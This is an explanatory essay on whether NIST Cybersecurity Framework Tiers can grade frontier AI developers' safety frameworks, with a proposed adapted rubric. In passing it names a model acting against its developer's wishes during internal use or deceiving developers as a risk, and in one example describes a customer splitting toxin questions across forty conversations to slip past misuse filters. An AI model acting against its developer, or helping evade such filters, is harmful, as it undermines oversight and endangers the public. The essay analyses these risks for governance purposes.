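# Grading frontier AI developers with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework's four Tiers, and where such grades mislead

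## The NIST Tiers and the safety frameworks of AI developers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), which is voluntary guidance on how organisations can manage cybersecurity risk. The CSF's four Tiers describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages that risk, from Partial (the lowest) to Adaptive (the highest).

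Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, have a different kind of risk to manage. Someone might use a model to make a biological weapon or break into a water utility's computers, or the model might act against its developer's wishes. Many of these companies have published policies for such cases, generally called safety frameworks, under names like "Responsible Scaling Policy" and "Preparedness Framework".

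### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published the first version in 2014 as guidance for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and banking, and version 1.1 in 2018. Both were titled "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity". NIST dropped that title for version 2.0, published in February 2024, which is meant for organisations of every size and sector, including governments, universities and charities (NIST, 2024). Version 2.0 gives more weight to governance and supply chains, and its most visible addition is a sixth heading, Govern.

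NIST calls these headings Functions. Each one groups outcomes that risk management should bring about. Under Govern, an organisation sets its strategy, policy, responsibilities and risk tolerance. Under Identify, it works out what systems, data and suppliers it has and what could go wrong with them. Protect covers safeguards such as access control and staff training. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers containing and reporting them, and Recover covers getting systems running again. NIST draws the Functions as a wheel with Govern at the centre, because governance shapes how an organisation carries out the other five.

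The Functions divide into 22 Categories, and these divide into Subcategories, each of which is a single outcome. One Subcategory under Protect, for example, is that the organisation makes, protects, maintains and tests backups. NIST does not prescribe how to do this, so a hospital and a bakery can use different means. Either can also decide that another outcome matters more.

An organisation writes a Profile to record where it stands. A Current Profile lists the outcomes the organisation achieves now, or is trying to achieve, and the extent to which it achieves each. A Target Profile lists the outcomes it has chosen to aim for. A Profile can cover a whole company or something much narrower, such as its financial systems or its defences against ransomware. The organisation compares the two Profiles, draws up a plan to close the gaps, carries it out and updates the Profile. It can repeat these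 steps as often as it likes.

### The four Tiers

NIST's table of the Tiers has two columns. The governance column corresponds to the Govern Function, which covers who decides about risk and on what basis. The management column corresponds to the other five Functions, which cover the daily work of finding risks, reducing them and dealing with attacks.

At Tier 1 (Partial), an organisation applies its risk strategy ad hoc and decides what to fix first without formally considering its objectives or the threats it faces. The organisation as a whole has little awareness of its cybersecurity risks and handles them irregularly, case by case. It may have no process for departments to tell each other about security problems. It is generally unaware of the risks from its suppliers and the products it buys.

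At Tier 2, Risk Informed, management has approved the risk practices, though perhaps not as policy for the whole organisation. The organisation bases its priorities on its risk objectives, the threat environment or the needs of the business. It knows that it has cybersecurity risks but lacks a common approach to them, and only some levels consider security when they set objectives. Staff assess risks, but typically not on a recurring basis or in a way that someone else could repeat, and they share information informally. The organisation also knows about the risks from its suppliers but does not respond to them consistently or formally.

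At Tier 3, Repeatable, the organisation formally approves its practices and writes them into policy. It defines its procedures, implements them "as intended" and reviews them. It also updates its practices regularly as its business, the threats and the technology change. One approach to managing risk covers the whole organisation, which routinely shares security information internally. Staff have the knowledge and skills their roles require, and consistent methods for responding when a risk changes. Security executives talk regularly with other executives. Written agreements set baseline requirements for suppliers, and the organisation monitors whether those arrangements work.

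The words "as intended" occur in both columns at Tier 3 and nowhere below it. An organisation where half the staff ignore the practices that management approved can therefore fit the description of Tier 2 but not Tier 3.

On the governance side, Tier 4 (Adaptive) mostly adds integration with the rest of the business. Executives monitor cybersecurity risk in the same context as financial risk, and they understand how it affects the organisation's objectives when they make decisions. The budget reflects current risks, predicted risks and the organisation's risk tolerance. Risk management has become part of the culture. On the management side, the organisation changes its practices based on past incidents and indicators that predict new ones, and it responds in good time as attackers become more sophisticated. It has real-time or near real-time information about supplier risks, and it constantly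 shares information internally and with authorised third parties.

### Who selects a Tier, and what for

NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using the CSF Tiers* (2024) explains that an organisation's own leadership generally selects the Tier that the organisation "should be meeting". NIST designed the Tiers for this management decision, not as marks for an examiner to award. The organisation then uses the selected Tier in its Profiles. In NIST's example, leaders choose Tier 2 for the Identify and Protect Functions. The Current Profile records how well the organisation now matches the Tier 2 description in each Category of those Functions, and the Target Profile records the improvements it still needs.

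Leaders can also use a Tier as an internal benchmark, to tell staff how seriously the organisation means to take cybersecurity and to track progress. When choosing one, NIST suggests that they weigh current practices, threats, legal requirements, information sharing, business objectives, supply chains and resources. The chosen Tier should be feasible and reduce risks to critical assets to a level the organisation accepts. Organisations don't have to aim for Tier 4, but NIST encourages them to move up where risks or legal mandates call for it or a cost-benefit analysis favours it. NIST does not regard the Tiers as maturity levels, which are steps on a scale with fixed criteria.

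NIST labels its table of Tier descriptions a "notional illustration", and under the guide, users can adapt the descriptions, write new ones or keep a set they already have. They can apply a Tier to the whole organisation, one Function or one Category, and can use the governance column alone if they care only about governance.

To see what a change of Tier involves, suppose a firm with 600 employees makes industrial pumps at three plants. The managing director has approved the head of IT's rules for passwords and software updates. The head office follows them, but the plants largely do as they please. The firm last assessed its risks two years ago, when an insurer asked. When an administrator hears of a new scam, she messages a colleague. The firm knows that its payroll contractor holds the staff's bank details but has not asked how the contractor protects them. This firm is at Tier 2 because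 it knows its main risks and has acted on several of them.

Then ransomware stops production at a competitor, and the board decides that the firm should be at Tier 3. The firm adopts one security policy for all its plants. The IT department assesses risks every year by the same method and reports each month to the heads of finance and production. The payroll contractor signs an agreement with minimum security requirements, and a named employee checks that the contractor meets them. When the firm begins to sell pumps that customers can monitor over the internet, the policy requires a new risk assessment before launch. The firm could make all these changes without buying new security software, whereas it could have spent heavily on software and stayed at Tier 2 because each plant configured it differently.

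### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The policies differ in length and ambition, but most have the same basic components.

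A safety framework starts with a list of risk domains, the kinds of severe harm that the developer commits to watch for. Three are especially common: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up the development of more dangerous models. Some developers add large-scale manipulation of people, or models that deceive their developers. Cohere has a different kind of list, which includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

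For each domain, the developer works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and which abilities it would need. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger controls become necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and while the model is still in development if it reaches Critical.

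The developer then has to test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that performs badly because of poorly written instructions looks safer than it is. METR found that seven of the twelve policies state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, and nine specify when or how often tests take place. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

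Most thresholds are described in words, which leaves room for judgment about whether a model has reached one, though xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. Developers also differ enormously in the size of the harm they have in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets the definitions side by side. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion. Anthropic has two documents, and the one it wrote for legal compliance starts at more than fifty deaths or $1 billion. More generally, developers lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a given capability to that level, according to the *International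 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the framework calls for controls, meaning measures that lower the risk. Nearly all the policies cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. All twelve policies also include measures for models in use, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, or limits on who gets access. As a last resort, nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, by METR's count. Those counts now overstate the industry's commitment to stopping. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

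The safety frameworks tend to give less detail about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the controls suffice. Every policy in METR's comparison contains some provision for accountability, but these provisions can take many forms. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the accounts of how a model could cause harm, but the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. At xAI, it found no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment.

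Some developers are now legally required to maintain a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar provisions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define "systemic risk tiers". These describe how dangerous a model is and are unrelated to NIST's Tiers, which describe how an organisation behaves.

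### The Seoul commitments, and the developers with no framework

Companies wrote the earliest frameworks on their own initiative. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 16 companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16, which include the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, which now operates as Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

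The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), outlines much of what the later frameworks cover. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose those thresholds, and state how they will keep risks below them. They agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and resources. In the extreme, they undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

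Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline, which suggests that the promise had an effect. But the commitments carried no penalty, and several signatories missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

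Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had no public safety framework in June 2026: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai had both promised one at Seoul. The three Chinese companies had signed a domestic set of commitments, one of which asks them to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but none had turned that commitment into a published policy. The lack of a public framework leaves outsiders with much less evidence to judge these companies by, but it does not prove that they do nothing. The institute credits Z.ai with some arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy that involves both its model developers and its security team.

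Developers have since made more voluntary promises. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". All six already had safety frameworks.

### Can the Tiers grade the developers?

The CSF covers attacks on an organisation's own systems and data, so only one part of a typical safety framework, the security of model weights, is clearly within its scope. A safety framework deals mainly with harm that a model could do to people outside the company, who have no say in how much risk its leaders accept. NIST addresses the wider risks of AI in a separate publication, the AI Risk Management Framework.

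Little in the Tier descriptions is specific to computers. Most of the sentences would still make sense with "risks from AI models" in place of "cybersecurity risks". They cover things that readers cannot learn from a safety framework alone: whether the company carries out its policy as intended, whether its executives weigh these risks in business decisions, and whether it learns from incidents. NIST allows the descriptions to be rewritten, but it intended leaders to choose a Tier for their own organisation. If frontier developers were graded this way, outsiders would assign the Tier, largely from public documents. No one appears to have published such an attempt. Can the Tiers grade how frontier developers manage the risks from their models, and would a high grade mean that the risk is low?

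## How a Tier differs from a maturity level and from an outcome

Suppose a grader is assessing how well a hospital protects its patient records against ransomware. To assess an outcome, a result that risk management should achieve, the grader could check whether the hospital can restore the records from backups within a day. To assign a maturity level, the grader would apply fixed criteria, such as whether staff practise a full restoration every six months and record how long it takes. The hospital reaches a level if it meets all the criteria for that level. To choose a Tier, the grader would judge how rigorously the hospital manages risk as a whole by checking whether management has approved a backup policy, whether every department follows it, and whether anyone revises it when the threats change.

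An organization's Tier may not match the outcomes it achieves. A hospital with no backup policy may have a conscientious technician who copies the records every night and checks the copies. The hospital is at Tier 1 but achieves the outcome as long as she is there to do the work. Another hospital may have a backup policy that every department follows and reviews each year, which fits Tier 3, and still lose its records when ransomware encrypts the backups too. A frontier developer can likewise follow an approved procedure for testing its misuse filters and still release a model whose filters fail.

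### NIST's warnings about maturity levels

NIST used to warn readers not to confuse Tiers with maturity levels. *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, a NIST web page from 2015, states that the Tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels". An organisation should instead use them to review its activities and decide whether it has integrated cybersecurity into its wider risk management well enough for its mission, legal duties and appetite for risk. Tier 2 may therefore be enough for one organisation but not for another.

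NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2018) repeated the warning that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels". Somewhat confusingly, NIST encouraged organisations at Tier 1 to consider moving to Tier 2 or higher in the same sentence. It added that successful use of the CSF depends on achieving the outcomes in the Target Profile, "not upon Tier determination".

Version 2.0 has no such warning in its section on the Tiers or in the appendix that describes them. NIST had already dropped it from the section on Tiers in the 2023 public draft. In that draft, NIST still stated that not every organisation needs to be at Tier 3 or 4, but it left this out of the final section. Someone who reads only those pages of version 2.0 finds four numbered steps and a "progression" from informal responses to agile ones, and could easily take them for a maturity scale.

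NIST probably did not change its mind. In its *CSF 2.0 Concept Paper*, circulated in early 2023, it promised to explain better how the Tiers relate to maturity models but declined to supply a maturity model. It argued that organisations' risks, priorities and systems differ too much for one assessment method to suit them all. The Tiers section of the final CSF 2.0 does not contain the promised explanation.

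The same concept paper includes a definition of assessment as judging "against defined criteria", but the Tiers have no such criteria. At Tier 1 an organisation has "limited awareness" of its risks and at Tier 2 it has "an awareness", but nothing marks where one becomes the other. At Tier 3 it updates its practices "regularly", which could mean every month or every three years. Each Tier also combines several statements, and NIST gives no rule for an organisation that matches only some of them. A company with a formal security policy for all its staff but no knowledge of its suppliers' security is partly at Tier 3 and partly at Tier 1. Users may also rewrite the descriptions, so two organisations that both report Tier 3 may have used different text.

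NIST also does not treat a higher Tier as better in every case. Whether it advises an organisation to move up depends on that organisation's risks, mandates and costs. A bakery that stays at Tier 2 may have made the right decision, even though it would fall short on a maturity scale that required a higher level.

Jack Jones, chairman of the FAIR Institute, which promotes measuring cyber risk in numbers, objected to the lack of criteria for the Tiers. In *NIST CSF v2.0 Concept Paper Feedback*, Jones (2023) told NIST that organisations cannot compare their Tiers reliably unless everyone applies the same clearly defined criteria. He made an exception for service providers, which can compare their customers with one another using criteria they have written themselves. Anyone who graded all the frontier developers against a single written standard would be in the same position, though the grades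 would then depend as much on the grader's criteria as on NIST's.

### The levels that US inspectors general use

The US government has a true maturity scale for cybersecurity, which borrows the CSF's six Functions but not its Tiers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each federal agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog) or an outside auditor to independently evaluate the agency's information security every year. Evaluators work from the *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), instructions from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that remained in force for 2026.

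The instructions contain 25 questions, called metrics, and the evaluator rates the agency at one of five levels on each. The table below shows what each level means in general and, as an example, what it requires on the risk strategy metric.

| Level | General description | Criteria on risk strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad Hoc | The agency has no formal policies and reacts to events. | It has no strategy that sets out its priorities and risk tolerance. |
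| 2. Defined | It has written policies but does not apply them consistently. | It has such a strategy, and the people concerned have agreed on its objectives. |
| 3. Consistently Implemented | It applies its policies consistently but lacks measures of their effectiveness. | It applies the strategy everywhere, from the whole agency down to single systems, and adjusts it to the threats. |
| 4. Managed and Measurable | It collects measures of effectiveness across the agency and makes changes based on them. | It uses qualitative and quantitative data to judge whether its risk management works. |
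| 5. Optimized | Its policies are thoroughly routine, and it updates them regularly as threats and technology change. | It monitors its risk management in near real time and uses predictive analysis to adjust the strategy in advance. |

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that issues the guidance, regards Level 4 as an effective level of security, so an agency can fall short of it. Auditors working for the NARA Office of Inspector General (2025), the watchdog of the National Archives, put the agency at Level 2 in three Functions and Level 3 in the other three, and concluded that its security programme was not effective. An agency can also lose a level. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fell from Level 4 to Level 2 in fiscal 2025, according to SC Media's *Audit finds weakened CFPB cybersecurity program*. It had failed to keep up the security authorisations for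 its systems, and it had lost staff as well as contractors' help with monitoring and testing.

Evaluators still have to use judgment. An inspector general may call a programme effective below Level 4 if that suits the agency's risks, but must comment on every metric that falls short. In the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), contractors evaluated the council, a federal body that uses penalties from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to restore the coast. They rated it at Level 4 overall but at Level 3 for Identify, Respond and Recover, and still found all six Functions effective. The council's office network is a group of laptops on a leased connection, with no servers, so Level 3 probably leaves it less exposed than it would leave a large department. Someone who disagrees can look up the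 rating on each metric and the criteria behind it.

A maturity level still differs from an outcome. The general description of Level 4 requires an agency to measure how well its policies work and make changes in response. It does not specify how good the results have to be, so an agency could reach Level 4 with fairly poor results, provided that it acts on them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) put the Environmental Protection Agency at Level 4 overall and on 19 of the 25 metrics, but also identified deficiencies in its programme. To limit this problem, the budget office tells evaluators to look at security incidents, the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and progress on earlier recommendations before they decide whether a programme is effective.

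### Do the Tiers rate only process?

NIST's wording has varied on whether the Tiers describe the rigour of an organisation's practices or of its outcomes. In the 2023 draft, the Tiers characterised the rigour of governance and management "outcomes". In the final version, of February 2024, NIST wrote "practices" instead. Eight months later, in the *Quick-Start Guide for Using the CSF Tiers*, NIST returned to "outcomes" and also wrote that the Tiers "capture an organization's outcomes over a range".

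The choice of word matters little, because the CSF uses "outcome" broadly. Some of its outcomes are results in the everyday sense, such as "Incidents are contained". Others are completed management work. For instance, an organisation achieves one of the outcomes under Govern by establishing, communicating and maintaining statements of its risk tolerance, which it can do even if it stops no attacks. A Tier that captures "outcomes" in this sense could still be a grade for process.

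The Tier descriptions themselves are better evidence. Under CISA's instructions, which use a definition from another NIST publication, a security control is effective when staff have implemented it correctly, it operates as intended, and it produces the desired outcome. The descriptions of Tiers 1 and 2 cover who approves practices, what informs priorities, and who knows about which risks. They do not address any of the three conditions for effectiveness.

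At Tier 3 the organisation's policies are "implemented as intended", and it monitors the risks to its assets "consistently and accurately". An assessor cannot confirm either from the policy documents. Monitoring is accurate only if it matches the state of the systems, so "accurately" sets a standard for how well the process works. Tier 4 goes further, describing an organisation that responds "in a timely and effective manner to evolving, sophisticated threats". A response that follows the plan but leaves the intruder in the network is not effective.

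Suppose that two years after the industrial pump manufacturer moved from Tier 2 to Tier 3, its board claims Tier 4. The company bases its security budget on a forecast of threats. The board reviews cyber risk alongside debt and exchange rates. A subscription service alerts the company within minutes when a supplier has a security problem, and a team writes up the lessons of every incident. An assessor who read only the company's documents would find a match for nearly every sentence in the Tier 4 description.

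Then she asks for the incident log. In March, an intruder got into the system customers use to monitor their pumps. The firm noticed eleven weeks later, and only because a customer complained. The team met promptly, wrote up the lessons and changed three procedures. In September, another intruder got in the same way. The firm has the procedures of Tier 4, but its response was neither timely nor effective, so she cannot honestly award that Tier.

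If the log is empty, the firm may have stopped every attack, but it may also have faced no competent attacker, or failed to notice one. She could arrange a simulated attack and time the response. Without that or comparable evidence, she has no grounds to say that the firm responds effectively, and should leave Tier 4 undecided. Likewise, a frontier developer that claims to respond effectively when people evade its misuse filters would have to show how long it took to detect the evasions and whether its corrections held.

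The Tiers mostly grade process, though the higher ones include some conditions on performance. Even good evidence that an organization meets those conditions would not show that its remaining risk is low, because risk also depends on how often threats arrive and how much damage one successful attack would do. A bank might respond well to nine attacks in ten and lose more in the tenth than a village library with no security policy could ever lose. The CSF puts outcomes in the Profile, which is why NIST, in version 1.1, judged success by the Target Profile and not by the Tier.

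### The case for using the Tiers as a maturity scale anyway

Many organisations use the Tiers as a maturity scale despite NIST's warnings. Before writing version 2.0, NIST asked for feedback and learned that some organisations used the Tiers to help measure their programmes' maturity, and even to rate single Subcategories. Ali (2023), commenting on the draft, suggested that NIST relabel the Tiers "maturity levels or maturity tiers". Auditing firms tend to grade their clients' use of the CSF on a scale from Capability Maturity Model Integration, a general model for rating an organisation's processes. Packt's *Tiers*, part of a book on the CSF, says this practice changes the framework's original intention.

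People have good reasons to use the Tiers as grades. Many security staff, executives and auditors already know the four names, so a grade needs little explanation. The Tiers also take little effort to apply, because their descriptions fill two pages, whereas the guide for federal evaluators runs to more than a hundred. Someone who adds fixed criteria to the Tiers breaks no NIST rule, although the result is their own scale with NIST's labels.

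The case for common criteria is stronger for frontier developers than for the CSF's usual audience. NIST refused to set a single method of assessment because the CSF's users, such as hospitals and bakeries, have little in common. Frontier developers are few, they sell similar products, and their safety frameworks cover many of the same dangers. They need less of the flexibility that NIST wanted to preserve, and common criteria are more useful to a public that wants to compare them.

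Jones criticised people for applying the Tiers to single Subcategories, which gives unreliable scores because the Tiers describe a whole programme. He accepted that proper maturity models can characterise processes, and that better processes often improve controls. But he called it a "considerable and often flawed leap of faith" to read a maturity score as a measure of how well controls work. Adding criteria to the Tiers would therefore make the grades more consistent, but not necessarily more informative about risk.

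To work as a maturity scale, the Tiers would need wording that the assessed organisation cannot change and criteria that an assessor can mark as met or not met. For example, "regularly updated" could become "reviewed within the past twelve months and after every serious incident". The scale would also need a rule for organisations that meet only some of the criteria. Someone other than the organisation would have to decide which Tier is high enough, as the budget office does for federal agencies.

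Assessors would also need guidance on evidence, and NIST's Tier descriptions don come with a list of what to examine. For inspectors general, CIGIE's *FY 2025 Inspector General Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA)* (2025), a guide from their joint council, suggests documents for the levels of each metric. Evaluators can also watch a defence in operation, examine data on response times or the number of incidents, check what an agency did about weaknesses exposed by a penetration test, and ask for examples of how it adjusted its controls to a new threat.

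Jones proposed defining the steps by results. An organisation would receive a separate grade for each Subcategory, based on how much of its environment (its systems, devices and data) reliably achieves the outcome. Less than 50 per cent would be Tier 1, 50 to 75 per cent Tier 2, 75 to 90 per cent Tier 3, and anything higher Tier 4. "Reliably" means that the controls work more than 95 per cent of the time wherever the organisation applies them. The share also has to include all of the organisation's most important assets. A company that reliably protects the stored data on 85 per cent of its machines would be at Tier 3, but it would be at Tier 1 if its customer database were on one of the other machines.

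This would bring the grade much closer to an outcome, and an organisation without data could start with expert estimates. But the percentages suit office computers better than frontier models. A misuse filter that blocks 96 per cent of dangerous requests would count as reliable by Jones's standard. If each request has an independent 4 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* requests succeeds is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, or about 50 per cent after 17 requests and 87 per cent after 50. A single success might be enough to cause harm on the scale that safety frameworks address, so the criterion would have to cover all of a determined person's attempts.

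## The four Tiers rewritten for frontier AI developers

The rubric below rewrites the Tiers for frontier AI developers, as NIST allows, and adds conditions that outsiders can check. NIST has not endorsed it, and no developer or auditor has used it. The closest thing to a precedent is *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024), which rated an OpenAI safety document partly by the ideals behind the Tiers.

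### The rubric

| Tier | Governance | Management | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Partial | The developer has no approved safety framework. Executives weigh severe risks release by release, if at all. | Staff choose tests and controls case by case. | The developer has published no framework. Test results accompany some releases but not others, and the tests change without explanation. |
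| 2. Risk Informed | Management has approved a framework, but it leaves out some severe risks, some models or internal use. | Staff test for dangerous capabilities, but no rule fixes when. The developer has terms of use but enforces them unevenly. | The published framework has these gaps, or has phrases like "when appropriate" where a trigger should be. |
| 3. Repeatable | The framework sets a threshold for each severe risk to the public, covers internal use, and names who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what happens next. | Fixed triggers start the tests. Staff follow the framework as written and keep records. The developer enforces its terms of use. | The framework states the thresholds, triggers and decision-maker. A dated report exists for every model that met a trigger. Published records or an auditor confirm that staff followed the framework. |
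| 4. Adaptive | Forecasts of what future models will be able to do shape budgets and release plans. | The developer builds and tests controls before a model reaches the threshold that calls for them. After incidents and near misses, it changes its practices and documents the changes. | Dated forecasts exist, which anyone can later compare with test results. Tests of the controls predate the crossing. Incident reports list the changes that followed. |

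Governance and management receive separate grades, each covering the whole column rather than single safeguards. A developer is at Tier 3 in a column only if it meets every Tier 3 condition there, and at Tier 4 only if it also meets every Tier 4 condition. A developer that falls short of Tier 3 in governance is at Tier 2 if it has an approved framework. One that falls short of Tier 3 in management is at Tier 2 if it routinely tests for dangerous capabilities.

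Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to distinguish between having no evidence that a company does something and having evidence that it does not. An assessor who uses the rubric should therefore mark each condition as met, not met or unknown. If a developer keeps its records secret, for example, its management grade might be "Tier 2, possibly Tier 3". A developer with no published framework is graded Tier 1, but that grade is based only on public evidence.

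A fixed trigger is a written condition that makes testing compulsory, such as the end of training, a fourfold increase in the computing power that goes into a model, or six months since the last test. It lets an outsider check whether a developer repeats its tests. Without one, the people who want to launch a model can also choose when to test it for problems that could stop the launch.

The framework must also name the person (by post) or committee that decides, and state what they can do. A job title isn't enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and gave one only 25 per cent for a senior post in charge of responsible AI, because the company had not clearly defined the responsibilities. It also scored go/no-go protocols (rules for deciding whether a project proceeds), procedures for raising concerns with senior management, advisers who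 can challenge executives, and audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, so an assessor will often have to mark "staff follow the framework as written" as unknown.

Internal use means the developer's own use of a model, whether or not it releases that model. A framework that applies only to public products can miss months in which employees use a model to write code and run experiments, and in which thieves could steal it. It would also miss most of the risk that models speed up AI research, because a developer would do much of that research in-house.

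A Tier 4 developer forecasts that a model will cross a threshold and has the controls ready by the time the model is finished. A Tier 3 developer may test a finished model, find that it has crossed the threshold, and hold it back while engineers build the controls. Both might release equally safe models, but the Tier 3 developer has to delay releasing an expensive model while competitors sell theirs, and it may not choose to do that every time.

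A developer at Tier 4 must have test results for its controls, which brings the grade a little closer to measuring outcomes. But the rubric sets no pass mark for those tests, so the grade still mostly measures process. The rubric also omits some of NIST's Tier 4 text, notably the statement that risk management is part of the organisation's culture. An employee could probably judge that within a month, but an outsider can't judge it from published documents.

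Suppose a developer's board has approved a framework with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The framework calls for tests "before major releases". In April the company finishes training a model, and 300 engineers start to use it for programming and experiments. In August, two weeks before the launch, a team tests the model and finds that it can break into well-defended networks. The engineers have had this model for four months with no special controls, and nobody has broken the policy. The company is at Tier 2 in both columns.

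The board then adds a threshold for automated AI research and extends the framework to internal use. Staff now start testing each model when its training ends, before anyone outside the test team may use it, and repeat the tests every three months. The chief risk officer decides in writing who gets access. In November the next model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks. The officer restricts it to the test team, engineers spend ten weeks on monitoring and identity checks, and the company publishes a dated account. The company is at Tier 3 if it enforces its terms of use and an auditor confirms that staff followed the framework.

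To reach Tier 4, the company would have had to predict in the spring that its next model would probably cross the threshold by winter, and pay for the monitoring right away. If the prediction had been wrong, the company would have bought its controls too early, which is a much less serious mistake than getting them too late.

### Where the cybersecurity wording fails

The CSF treats an organisation's assets as things to secure and, after an incident, to restore. NIST lists these assets as data, hardware, software, systems, facilities, services and people. Model weights fit this scheme when the concern is theft or damage, but a model can also cause harm even when it is perfectly secure.

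Suppose a paying customer asks a model for help with a toxin. He spreads his questions over forty conversations so that none looks alarming, and the model answers them all. Security staff often classify incidents by whether an attacker stole data, altered it or made it unavailable. This customer did none of these, and the system worked as it does for a chemistry student.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) distinguish attacks on a model, which have an "effect on model", from attacks that use a model, which have an "effect on world". Catalogues of attackers' techniques typically covered the first kind, and Ee and colleagues proposed extending them to the second. They also advised those who maintain these catalogues to consider limiting public access, because a list of ways to misuse a model could help attackers. A developer's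 test reports can also help attackers, which is a good reason to let an auditor check some of the Tier 3 records on the public's behalf.

Even "effect on world", as they use the term, assumes that a malicious person is using the model. When a model acts against its developer's wishes during internal use, there is no outside attacker. Some cybersecurity practices still help, since companies already limit what any one employee can do and log what they did. But it is much easier to take away access from an employee who steals files than from a model that is also the company's main product.

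An asset inventory also gives less information about a model than about ordinary equipment. A company that counts its laptops knows roughly what each can do. AI systems tend to be "more contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than other computer systems, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft. A developer may own a model for months before anyone discovers one of its abilities. The rubric therefore has capability tests where a cybersecurity assessor would expect an inventory.

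How quickly a developer should restore a model depends on why it went offline. A developer should quickly restore a model taken offline by a power cut, but if it shut the model down because it was helping someone break into hospitals, it should change the controls before restoring normal service. An assessor who rewarded short outages would penalise the developer for taking the time to do so.

The Tiers' treatment of suppliers also needs reversing, because most of the severe risk passes from a frontier developer to the companies that build products on its model and to their users. The rubric therefore covers the terms a developer sets for its customers and whether it enforces them. A bad supplier of chips, cloud computing or data could still expose the model's weights.

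The CSF does cover customers. One outcome under Govern is that the organisation understands and communicates the services that outsiders depend on. In their draft, Megas and colleagues give this outcome high priority for the security of AI systems, and advise organisations to tell users what a system is for, what its limits are and what to do when it makes mistakes. This advice helps customers who want to avoid harm, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants to cause it, and that customer's potential victims are not party to the contract.

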